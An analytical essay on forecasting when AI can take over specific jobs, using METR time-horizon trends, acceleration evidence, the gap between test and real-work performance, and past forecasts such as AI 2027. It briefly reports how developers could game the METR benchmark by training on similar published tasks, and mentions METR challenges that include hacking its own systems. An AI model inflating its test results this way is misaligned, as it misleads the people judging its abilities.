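Anyone who calculates a crossing date from a trend assumes that AI will keep improving at a steady pace. The fitted line doesn't include the causes of improvement, such as more computing power, better training methods and more data, so extending it means assuming that their combined effect will be the same each year as before.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, an online forecast from February 2026, computing power and time horizons have both historically grown three- to fourfold a year. At 3.5-fold a year, the horizon doubles about every 6.6 months. If computing power was driving that growth in direct proportion, and AI companies could afford only half as many doublings of it each year, the horizon would take about 13 months to double.

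### Exponential, faster or S-shaped?

METR compared steady doubling, or exponential growth, with growth by a fixed number of hours a year and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than the other two.

Growth could become faster than exponential if better AI speeds up AI research. It could also slow gradually, with each doubling taking longer than the last. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon and a first doubling time of 3.6 months.

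| Horizon to reach | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 2 | 7.2 months | 6.8 months | 7.6 months |
| 640 hours | 4 | 14 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 41,000 hours (about 20 years' work) | 10 | 36 months | 23 months | 57 months |

The unchecked bookkeeping job needs about 122 hours, less than two doublings away, so a gradual bend in the trend would move its date by only a week or two. For a project that would take a person 20 years, the shape of the curve affects the date more than almost anything else. The accelerating curve can't continue forever, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into 36 months.

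An S-shaped curve starts out looking exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is

H = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

H is the time horizon at date t, L is the ceiling, k sets the growth rate, and m is the date when the horizon reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the curve is almost identical to the exponential L × e^(k(t − m)). Doubling the ceiling and moving m one doubling time later leaves that exponential unchanged, so forecasters can't use early data to distinguish the two ceilings.

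At any date, the S-curve is below its matching exponential by a fraction equal to the S-curve's horizon divided by its ceiling. If the horizon is 40 hours, the shortfall is 10% with a ceiling of 400 hours and 1% with a ceiling of 4,000 hours. METR's estimates for recent models are uncertain by a factor of two or more, so neither shortfall would be visible. METR gives the same reason for not fitting an S-curve, and adds that it has seen no evidence of growth slowing.

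*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) nevertheless fits two S-curves to METR's data, one for the ability of basic language models and one for the gains from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. It puts the first curve's midpoint just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the second's in the near future, followed by a plateau. S-curves had by far the smallest error of the three shapes it compared. However, between the paper's publication in February 2026 and November, METR's highest published horizon rose from about 12 hours to about a working week.

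The idea of two curves may be more useful than the predicted plateau. If each training method has its own S-curve, overall growth can stay close to exponential as long as researchers find a new method before gains from the last one level off, but METR's chart can't show whether they will.

### How the starting year changes the answer

METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of about seven months for models since 2019, a little over four for models since 2023 and about three for models since 2024. The estimates differ because growth sped up. The record horizon rose from 2 seconds with GPT-2 in early 2019 to 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, doubling about every seven months. It then doubled about every six months until o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and in just under four months on average until Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes a year later. A trend line that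 starts in 2019 mostly averages the slower years, which a line that starts in 2024 leaves out.

A shorter window better reflects current conditions but includes fewer models, so one unusual release has more influence. METR re-tested only 14 models for its January update, 11 of which had set records. On the old tasks, its 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which overlaps with the interval on the new tasks.

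The better starting year depends on why growth sped up. If the cause will last, the recent slope is the better guide. If it was a one-off gain, growth will return to something like the old slope, but from a higher level.

### Evidence that progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight curve shapes on four measures of AI ability. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier models and used it to predict later ones, then repeated the process, adding one more model to the fit each time. They judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. Testing predictions is fairer than testing the fit to past data, because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict poorly.

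Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics tests. The best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate.

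The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of test. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and learns from a score, so the method works best when a program can check the answer. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so any acceleration would be harder to detect.

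The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to check automatically. Bank reconciliations have checkable answers, so fast progress is more likely there than in, say, advising a client on whether to sell the business.

METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found signs of a second acceleration, starting around October 2025. It estimates that Anthropic's models have since then gained points on the company's own version of Epoch's index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to passages from the November 2026 report quoted by the blogger thezvi. Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published because it includes new models that the company hadn't released.

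METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the current speed-up. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, then on that estimate, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure properly. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The published evidence includes polls in which staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers those answers very weak evidence,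 because staff put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Toby Ord reads the published scores differently, because Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he puts the speed-up at about 1.4. 80,000 Hours calls this the strongest objection it has seen, but reports the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that METR's conclusion didn't rest mainly on the test scores. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Readers can't see that evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment. Some of METR's staff disagreed about the findings, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

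METR also notes that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. But an index can also miss progress. Scores on mathematics tests haven't risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun solving problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades.

### Has the whole field sped up?

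Mythos was well above Anthropic's earlier trend but not above the trend for all companies, according to an analysis by Ramez Naam that thezvi describes in *Claude Mythos #3*. Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead. thezvi thinks Anthropic's own trend is still the right comparison, because later Claude models will probably have the same strengths and weaknesses on the tests.

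That is reasonable for predicting Anthropic's next model. But a firm that wants its reconciliations done can buy from any company, so its crossing date depends on the best model available and doesn't move when one company catches up with another.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian article on the company's October report about its model Gemini 4 Argon. DeepMind's internal index, which combines 92 tests, had risen 30% faster since April 2026 than before (0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person's input.

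About six months of data can't rule out a modest speed-up, and 30% is also the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, so the two companies' results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the company's faster pace to AI helping to develop its successors. The article gives no measurement of this effect, so the October figures remain the better evidence.

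Argon scored above DeepMind's trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. Rising spending could therefore speed up progress even if AI did none of the research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes how better models could bring in more revenue, which would pay for more computing power and so lead to still better models. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

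Growth that depends on rising funding has to slow when funding rises more slowly. If a company's annual revenue grew tenfold each year from $50 billion, it would reach $5 trillion in two years, several times the highest annual revenue of any company so far. Funding also depends on how long investors will wait for a return. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects, and Mint reports that some investors worry about the return.

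### The case for a slowdown

*METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time in early 2026 at about 3.5 months and predicted a return to seven months, mainly because spending on reinforcement learning could not keep growing as fast as it had. Companies had been spending little on it, so they could increase that spending much faster than their total budget. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the total.

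Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 10% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows 3.5-fold. Reinforcement learning's share rises to 29% after one year and 82% after two. It can't grow tenfold again in the third year, because that would take more than twice the company's total training compute. If reinforcement learning caused the faster doubling, the extra speed would fade at about that point.

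*METR Time Horizons* estimates that continuing to scale up after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that computing power, data or a lack of better algorithms would hold back progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

When the forecast came out, the 80% horizons gave it some support. One commenter pointed out that they had grown quickly up to OpenAI's o3 and then returned to their earlier, slower rate, and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on that slower trend. Mythos Preview then reached an 80% horizon of about four hours, up from a little over one hour for Opus 4.6.

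The 50% horizon offers a rougher check. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in late November 2025. Doubling every seven months from there would have given a horizon of about 17 hours a year later, and doubling every 3.5 months would have given about 57 hours. If the doubling time had gradually lengthened from 3.5 to seven months over the year, the horizon would have reached about 32 hours. The reported figure of about 40 hours is well above 17, but too close to 32 to rule out a gradual slowdown.

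METR's November estimate of 3.6 months per doubling is more direct evidence that the slowdown hadn't arrived. The forecast's chart, which shows a full return to seven months per doubling by the end of 2026, looks wrong, but the forecast isn't quite settled because the deadline in its text is 2027.

### When the test causes the bend

The trend line can also bend because the test has reached its limit, which was about 16 hours for METR's older tasks. Once a model passes nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on the few it fails.

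Faulty tasks can then make progress seem to stop, because even a better model can't pass them without cheating. Errors in the human times can instead make progress look faster than it is. METR estimated the times for 26 long tasks without timing anyone on them. If those estimates were twice the true times, the measured horizon would show one extra doubling as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

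The analysis also matters more near the ceiling. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of earlier models fell by less, so the mistake had made growth look slightly too fast. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress at the faster pace.

Harder tests take a lot of skilled work to build. To time two people on each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours, METR would need 4,000 hours, plus more to replace the people who fail. The entire first version of its tests took 2,529. Meanwhile, the models keep improving. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had been adding new models to its chart one by one, but stopped after Claude Mythos in May 2026. The next results came in November, on the new tasks.

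Horizons above the ceiling can be estimated from another measure. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a post on the statistics blog abstatisticalconsulting, uses Anthropic's index to estimate a horizon of 20 hours for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34 hours for Mythos Preview at launch, down from an earlier estimate of 40. The method assumes that the relation between index points and hours stays the same beyond the range where anyone has measured both.

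METR itself reported only that an early version of Mythos Preview was above 16 hours, too high for its older tasks to measure accurately. The horizon reached 40 hours in November. That is growth of 1.3 doublings from 16 hours, but only a quarter of a doubling from 34 hours, which would look like a near standstill. Before a manager moves a crossing date because the line has bent, it is worth checking whether the same models also show the bend on a different test.

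### Starting from the task instead of the trend

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that forecasts for tasks AI can't do at all should start from how hard the task is, not from a trend. If models score zero year after year, the trend is flat, and extending it puts success decades or centuries away. Yet AI has repeatedly gone from failing a kind of task to doing it well within a few years. Erdil accepts that trends are often the better guide for tasks AI can already do at a basic level.

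Erdil cites earlier forecasts as evidence. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do well where a programmer could write out the rules in advance. Modern AI instead learns from examples, and often nobody can say what rules it follows. Later, economists described AI as a prediction tool, which was accurate until models began writing and programming. A 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do included neither programming nor mathematics. In each case, Erdil thinks, people assumed that future AI would be a better version of the current kind.

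Erdil's alternative uses the human brain as proof of what is possible. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a person reaches 30 after about 10⁹ seconds, so learning what an adult knows takes about 10²⁴ calculations. The largest AI training runs passed that level around 2023. AI still couldn't do everything people can, so he concludes that the missing part is a learning method as good as the brain's.

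Evolution found such a method using at most 10⁴⁵ calculations, a limit that Erdil bases on physics. AI developers had used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. Erdil assumes that the amount needed to find the method is equally likely to fall in any tenfold step between what they have used and 10⁴⁵, and expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, that covers three of the 15 remaining steps:

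chance of finding the method by 2030 = 3 / 15 = 20%

He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true chance should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing power.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every step is equally likely. Erdil adopts it because there is no easy way to narrow the range, not because evidence supports it. If the upper limit were 10⁴⁰ instead of 10⁴⁵, the same calculation would give 30%. The calculation also treats all the computing power developers have used as a search for better learning methods, although much of it went into training models with existing methods.

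The approach is more useful for predicting which tasks AI will master first. Erdil expects early success where AI has plenty of data and people have no great natural advantage. That puts scientific reasoning ahead of sight and movement, which evolution refined for much longer. AI's recent mathematical proofs fit that prediction. But knowing the order doesn't tell a firm when AI will be able to do a particular job, and neither does the 10% figure, which is for AI that matches people in general. Current models can already do some bank reconciliations, so by Erdil's rule the bookkeeper's employer should use the trend.

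## Does success on test tasks carry over to real work?

METR's trend could continue exactly as drawn and still give a firm the wrong date, because it tracks success on test tasks. AI usually does worse on actual work than on test tasks that take people equally long. This shortfall is the real-work gap, and at any given success rate it can be expressed as a ratio:

real-work gap = time horizon on test tasks / time horizon on real work

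A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours on tests and four hours at work has a gap of ten.

### How test tasks differ from work

Kwa and colleagues' original paper lists five differences between its test tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which rules out most open-ended work. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to ration a scarce resource, and few penalize a single mistake. The agent's surroundings change little unless the agent changes them. In a bookkeeper's week, by contrast, a supplier may send a corrected invoice halfway through the reconciliation, the owner may not answer a question until Thursday, and money paid into the wrong account may never come back.

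Kwa and colleagues used 16 "messiness" factors to rate the tasks that take people at least a minute, and found that AI did worse on the messier ones. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* should have been METR's main result. But those models date from early 2025 or before, and the best 50% horizon has since grown about twentyfold. Kwa and colleagues also found that AI was improving at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that messiness lowered the trend line without flattening it.

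The choice of tasks can also make progress look faster. In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR said it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Such tests therefore seldom include work that is likely to stay out of reach for longer. In the same note, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

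AI companies can also train their models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take people one to four hours. Most tasks of about that length were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, and METR had published descriptions of them. A company could buy or generate similar exercises and train on them, which would raise its model's horizon more than its usefulness at work.

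### Who did METR time?

Witkin considers the human completion times a more serious problem than the tasks. Most of the original tasks that take longer than a minute come from a collection called HCAST. METR recruited 140 people for HCAST, mainly through its employees' professional contacts. The chart used 286 successful attempts at 97 of these tasks, or about three per task. Witkin argues that three people from one social network can't show how long a task takes programmers in general.

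He also objects that METR paid these people by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. Bonuses partly offset this. Anyone who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average number of hours people took on the task, and the fastest person got a further bonus of twice that amount. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would earn $600 for succeeding in four hours, and $900 for succeeding in three and being the fastest. Someone who had no chance of being the fastest would still earn more by taking longer.

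Models may also have seen some of the answers during training. About a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of related tasks behind the chart, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public instructions. Memorised answers would raise success on only some tasks, making the results harder to interpret.

Errors in the human times affect the height of METR's trend line much more than its slope, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace many office workers. ErnestScribbler estimates that the times could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date when the trend line reaches a given task length by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the faster pace. A firm can avoid much of the problem by timing its own temp on its own task, but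 it would still be comparing that time with horizons from METR's sample.

### When people judge the result

Automated tests can pass work that a human reviewer would reject. METR says that AI performance "drops substantially" when people judge the whole result. In a 2025 study, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use. It typically lacked adequate tests or documentation, or didn't follow the project's style. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix code that had passed, roughly a third of the time the whole task would take by hand. So on some tasks, the model's code could still save a person most of an hour.

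METR followed this in March 2026 with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI solutions and decided whether they would accept each one. Maintainers are sometimes inconsistent, so METR also had them review human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. Unlike a human contributor, the AI had no chance to revise its work after feedback, so some of the rejected solutions may have needed only small changes.

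The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, launched it in October 2025. It tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

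The median project had taken a freelancer about 11.5 hours. On METR's average curve, a model with a 50% horizon of two and a half hours, close to the best at the time, would succeed on about a fifth of projects that long. The curve would match the observed 2.5% only if the model's horizon were about one-fifteenth as long. Part of the difference arises because drawing a building or editing a video requires skills that METR's software tasks don't test. The 2.5% figure is also more than a year old, so it is evidence of a gap in 2025 but a poor guide to what current models can do.

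### Tasks that call for judgment

METR's November 2026 update included tasks without a simple right answer. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and the staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

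METR's June progress report (2026) had already described a similar contrast. AI agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks, but they did much worse at work that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent. METR based this partly on eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight.

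Software can check a recreated program by comparing its output with the original's, but nobody has an automatic way to check whether a new test of AI is worth running. Even in a bank reconciliation, a bookkeeper may have to judge whether an odd payment is a mistake or fraud.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure how often AI agents succeed at tasks their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of the company's researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

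Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from its report that appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
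|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI's earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), explains how the company first estimated success. An AI agent classified researchers' requests by how long each would take a person and whether the work had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The company changed its method for the November report, but if a fifth of outcomes were still uncertain and left out, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%, compared with the reported 46%.

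According to the September report, people had also stepped in to help the agents at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. An agent can still be valuable if it often needs help. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

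OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones, and never improve. If the routine share of the work rises from 6% to 52%, the overall success rate goes from 23% to 46%. If researchers instead respond to better agents by giving them harder tasks, the success rate rises more slowly than the agents' ability.

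Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concludes that AI is automating parts of the company's research but that people remain involved. Agents handled 11.9% of code changes without human help in September, up from 7.5% in April, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*. This share measures how much work staff hand over completely, so it depends on their habits as well as on the model. Argon solved about half the tasks in one of the company's internal tests.

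### Naam's estimate of a gap of more than thirty

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the two companies' data to estimate that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He then estimates the horizons implied by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the rule that every five points double the 80% horizon. These are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times the real-work estimates.

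Both of those implied horizons are longer than the highest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces, which is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The rule may not hold that far beyond the measurements. Using METR's measured four hours instead would make the gaps 15 and 27. That comparison may be too generous to the AI, since the companies' newest models are probably better than Mythos Preview was.

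A larger part of the gap may come from whose times are used. METR's times come from people new to the work, and Naam notes that an expert who knows it might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, a task it counts as taking 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors more than two and a half hours. In that case, dividing both ratios by ten leaves gaps of about three and four. If the estimates refer to a newcomer, the gap of 33 remains.

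Real requests are also sometimes vague or impossible, which shortens the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 10% of requests were impossible for any model to satisfy. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model would have to succeed on 89% of the rest. On METR's average curve, the 80% horizon would then be 2.2 times shorter and the 50% horizon 1.3 times shorter. If 15% of requests were impossible, the 80% horizon would be five times shorter. If 20% were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

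Naam raised the success rates in the OpenAI figure to compensate for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools, so without the adjustment the gap would be larger than 33. He doesn't describe a similar adjustment for Google, which may explain some of the difference between 33 and 41. But a firm's own requests will sometimes be vague too, so the unadjusted rate is often more useful for planning.

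The true gap is probably larger than the measured one, because researchers are unlikely to give an agent work they expect it to fail at. The tasks they keep for themselves are therefore likely to be harder for AI than those in the data.

### Is the gap widening?

Naam also claims that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, a forecaster can't use METR's doubling time for real work.

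OpenAI's rates for March and October allow a rough check. The middle of the two-to-four-hour range is about 2.8 hours on a logarithmic scale, and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range is about 5.7. Drawing a straight line in log-odds through the two rates for each month gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
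| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon doubled every five months, slower than METR's latest pace of 3.6 months but faster than its original seven. At a fixed task length, the log-odds of success rose by 1.8 a year on the shorter tasks and 2.2 on the longer ones, close to the rate of about 2.0 on METR's trend.

Only the 80% horizon grew slowly, and it is the less reliable of the two because it relies on extending the line from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the line would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. Its doubling time would then be under eight months, so the slightly lower success rate would make progress look more than twice as fast.

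Naam had OpenAI's monthly data for tasks of different lengths, so his claim doesn't depend on this extrapolation. Still, four months is a short period, and researchers could have changed which tasks they handed over and how they wrote their requests. Someone running a dozen agents at once may write vaguer instructions than someone running one, which would cause more failures on short tasks even if the model had improved. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is changing.

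METR's study of SWE-bench solutions gives Naam some support. The share of AI solutions that maintainers would accept rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. METR was less sure of this difference in growth than of the gap between the two shares.

In the debate about AI timelines, Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's argument in reply to a critic who argued that several measures of AI, including METR's and Epoch's, all show rapid exponential growth. The measures' agreement is weak evidence about real work because they all rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers. There is strong evidence that AI does much worse at real work than on tests, but much weaker evidence that this gap is widening, at least for software and AI research.

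### Adjusting the crossing date

If the gap is constant, real work follows the same trend as the tests but some way behind. The forecaster multiplies the required horizon by the gap:

crossing date = today + doubling time × log₂(gap × required horizon / current horizon)

A gap of 33 adds five doublings, which is 18 months at the faster pace and nearly three years at seven months per doubling.

If the gap is widening, the horizon on real work doubles more slowly than the published one, and the forecaster has to use the longer doubling time in the formula. The table shows how this changes the forecast for the unchecked bookkeeping job, which needs a horizon of about 122 hours, compared with a best current horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks. The first column of dates assumes a constant gap. The other two use the doubling times from the rough check on OpenAI's data.

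| Gap today | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | late May 2027 | August 2027 | June 2029 |
| 3.3 | December 2027 | April 2028 | March 2032 |
| 33 | December 2028 | September 2029 | June 2037 |

For this job, 3.3 is a better starting point than 33, which may include a tenfold difference between experts and newcomers. Inside knowledge makes little difference to the time here, since the temp took no longer than the bookkeeper. In general, a forecaster who has already multiplied the task length by a context factor, or corrected for the field, should remove those differences from the gap before applying it, to avoid counting them twice.

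The last column is mainly a warning, because the 19-month figure is so fragile. But the dates in the bottom row run from 2028 to 2037, so for a job with a large gap, the growth rate on real work matters more than anything on METR's chart. A firm can estimate both the gap and that growth rate by giving AI a random sample of live jobs every few months, including any missing receipts and unclear instructions, and recording how many results the bookkeeper accepts without changes. The sample has to be random because a bookkeeper who picks the jobs may choose easier ones in one quarter and harder ones in the next, and the firm couldn't tell whether the AI or the selection had changed.

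## How have earlier crossing forecasts turned out?

A crossing forecast can be wrong about the slope of the trend or the level the job requires. It can also rely on a measure that reaches that level before AI can do the job. METR's 2025 extrapolation got the slope wrong. It projected that AI would be able to do one-month tasks in mid-2029, but the current trend points to the second half of 2027. Other forecasters also specified a curve, a level and a date clearly enough to check. The best known of their forecasts gives a date for AI that writes software as well as the best human programmers.

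### Choosing a horizon for the superhuman coder

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then develops into superintelligence, both in 2027. The group's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains how they dated the first step, the "superhuman coder".

The AI Futures Project started from METR's 80% chart, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 15 minutes. It then needed a level for the best human programmers, but people don't have a time horizon in the sense that AI does, because a good programmer can write both short and long programs and a poor one can write neither. METR had chosen one month as a round number, but the AI Futures Project asked forecasters and a specialist to estimate the level.

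One of them guessed a horizon of six weeks, with an 80% range from 16 hours to 4,000 hours, or two years of work. That range spans eight doublings, which at seven months each is more than four and a half years of progress. The range given by Eli Lifland, the group's in-house forecaster, went up to 1,200 years, because he thought METR's tasks might be so much easier than real work that a model would need a horizon that long on them to handle a few months of real work.

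The group also allowed for the possibility that the trend would speed up. People manage long projects by planning, remembering and breaking the work into stages, and if AI learned those skills, each doubling might be easier than the last. AI might also speed up AI research.

The resulting forecasts peaked in 2027 but had later medians of October 2027 for a METR researcher who helped with the estimate, December 2028 for Lifland, and January 2032 for the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch (2025) later said its expected time to superhuman coders was about three times the others'. Lifland's own median was 2030, later than his model forecast, because he expected the model to contain mistakes. He said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published it, 2027 was no longer any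 author's median.

### titotal's critique

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous critic titotal mainly criticized the accelerating version of the trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal argued that there was little evidence for this curve and that it largely determined the model's result.

The arithmetic supports the second point. If the first doubling takes D months, then *n* doublings take

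time = D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The total time for *n* doublings never exceeds 10D, however large *n* is. If D is five months, the horizon becomes infinite within 50 months, wherever it starts. Going from 15 minutes to one month of work takes 31 months, and going from 15 minutes to 1,200 years of work takes 46. With steady doubling, reaching the same two thresholds takes 47 and 116 months. On the accelerating curve, the disagreement over whether the required horizon is one month or 1,200 years therefore changes the date by only 15 months.

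titotal also found that a curve the group had published to illustrate its forecast didn't come from its model. Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted that there were some mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

The group has since accepted much of the criticism of its method. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon does, and that different views about acceleration can lead to very different dates. None of this shows that the 2027 date was wrong, since the earliest of the 2025 medians hasn't passed yet. But OpenAI's agents were still failing about half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, so the milestone is some way off.

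### How the dates moved

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The group also changed the milestone to the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

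The dates moved earlier again in April 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, the lower requirement would bring the date forward by 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The faster pace would shorten a wait of ten doublings by 15 months.

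In August the group added a measure it preferred to time horizons, called coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolated the uplift minus one:

wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which put the crossing 21 months away, in May 2028. The required uplift is less of a guess than the required time horizon was, but the current level is harder to measure. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would push it back to spring 2030.

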